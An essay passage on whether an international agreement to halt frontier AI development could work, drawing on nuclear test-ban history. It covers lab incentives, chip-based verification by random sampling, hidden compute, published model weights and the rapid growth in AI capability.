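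Axios calls the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would carry on even if the others stopped, but whether it is one depends on what the signers want. Someone who believes the race might kill everyone should prefer a joint halt to winning. That person would need proof that competitors had stopped, which verification could provide. Only penalties could restrain a company that would carry on even with that proof.

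The less flattering possibility is hard to dismiss because so much money is involved. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb, but no nuclear scientist had to give up a fortune in shares. AI companies have investors and a great many customers. A halt would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, whereas most people lost nothing when atmospheric nuclear tests ended. Governments have become customers too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships.

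Verification looks difficult but not hopeless. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a random sample. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Negotiators in 1963 could not even agree on seven inspections a year, but these checks would not require foreigners to search for tremors across a closed country.

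The calculation covers only declared chips, so the hard part is finding hidden ones. Better methods also let developers achieve the same results with less computing power, so a limit on chips would gradually stop working. Mauricio Baker, who compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023, still thought that enough preparation could make verification problems no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. The preparation would have to begin before a treaty, as the test-ban experts found in Geneva in 1958.

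In 1958 only three governments had nuclear weapons. The United States and China have authority over most of the leading AI companies, so an agreement between the two would cover much of the danger at first. Containing the technology would be harder than guarding enriched uranium, because once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run it and nobody can recall it. The agreement would therefore depend on controlling which models companies publish and protecting unpublished ones from theft.

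Diplomats also have less time. The ABM Treaty came eight years after the American paper at Udaipur, and missiles did not become thousands of times more capable in that period. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, that length would have grown about elevenfold in the two years between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit. The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice would partly address this problem because they would apply to any model that reached a given level of ability, including models built after governments signed.
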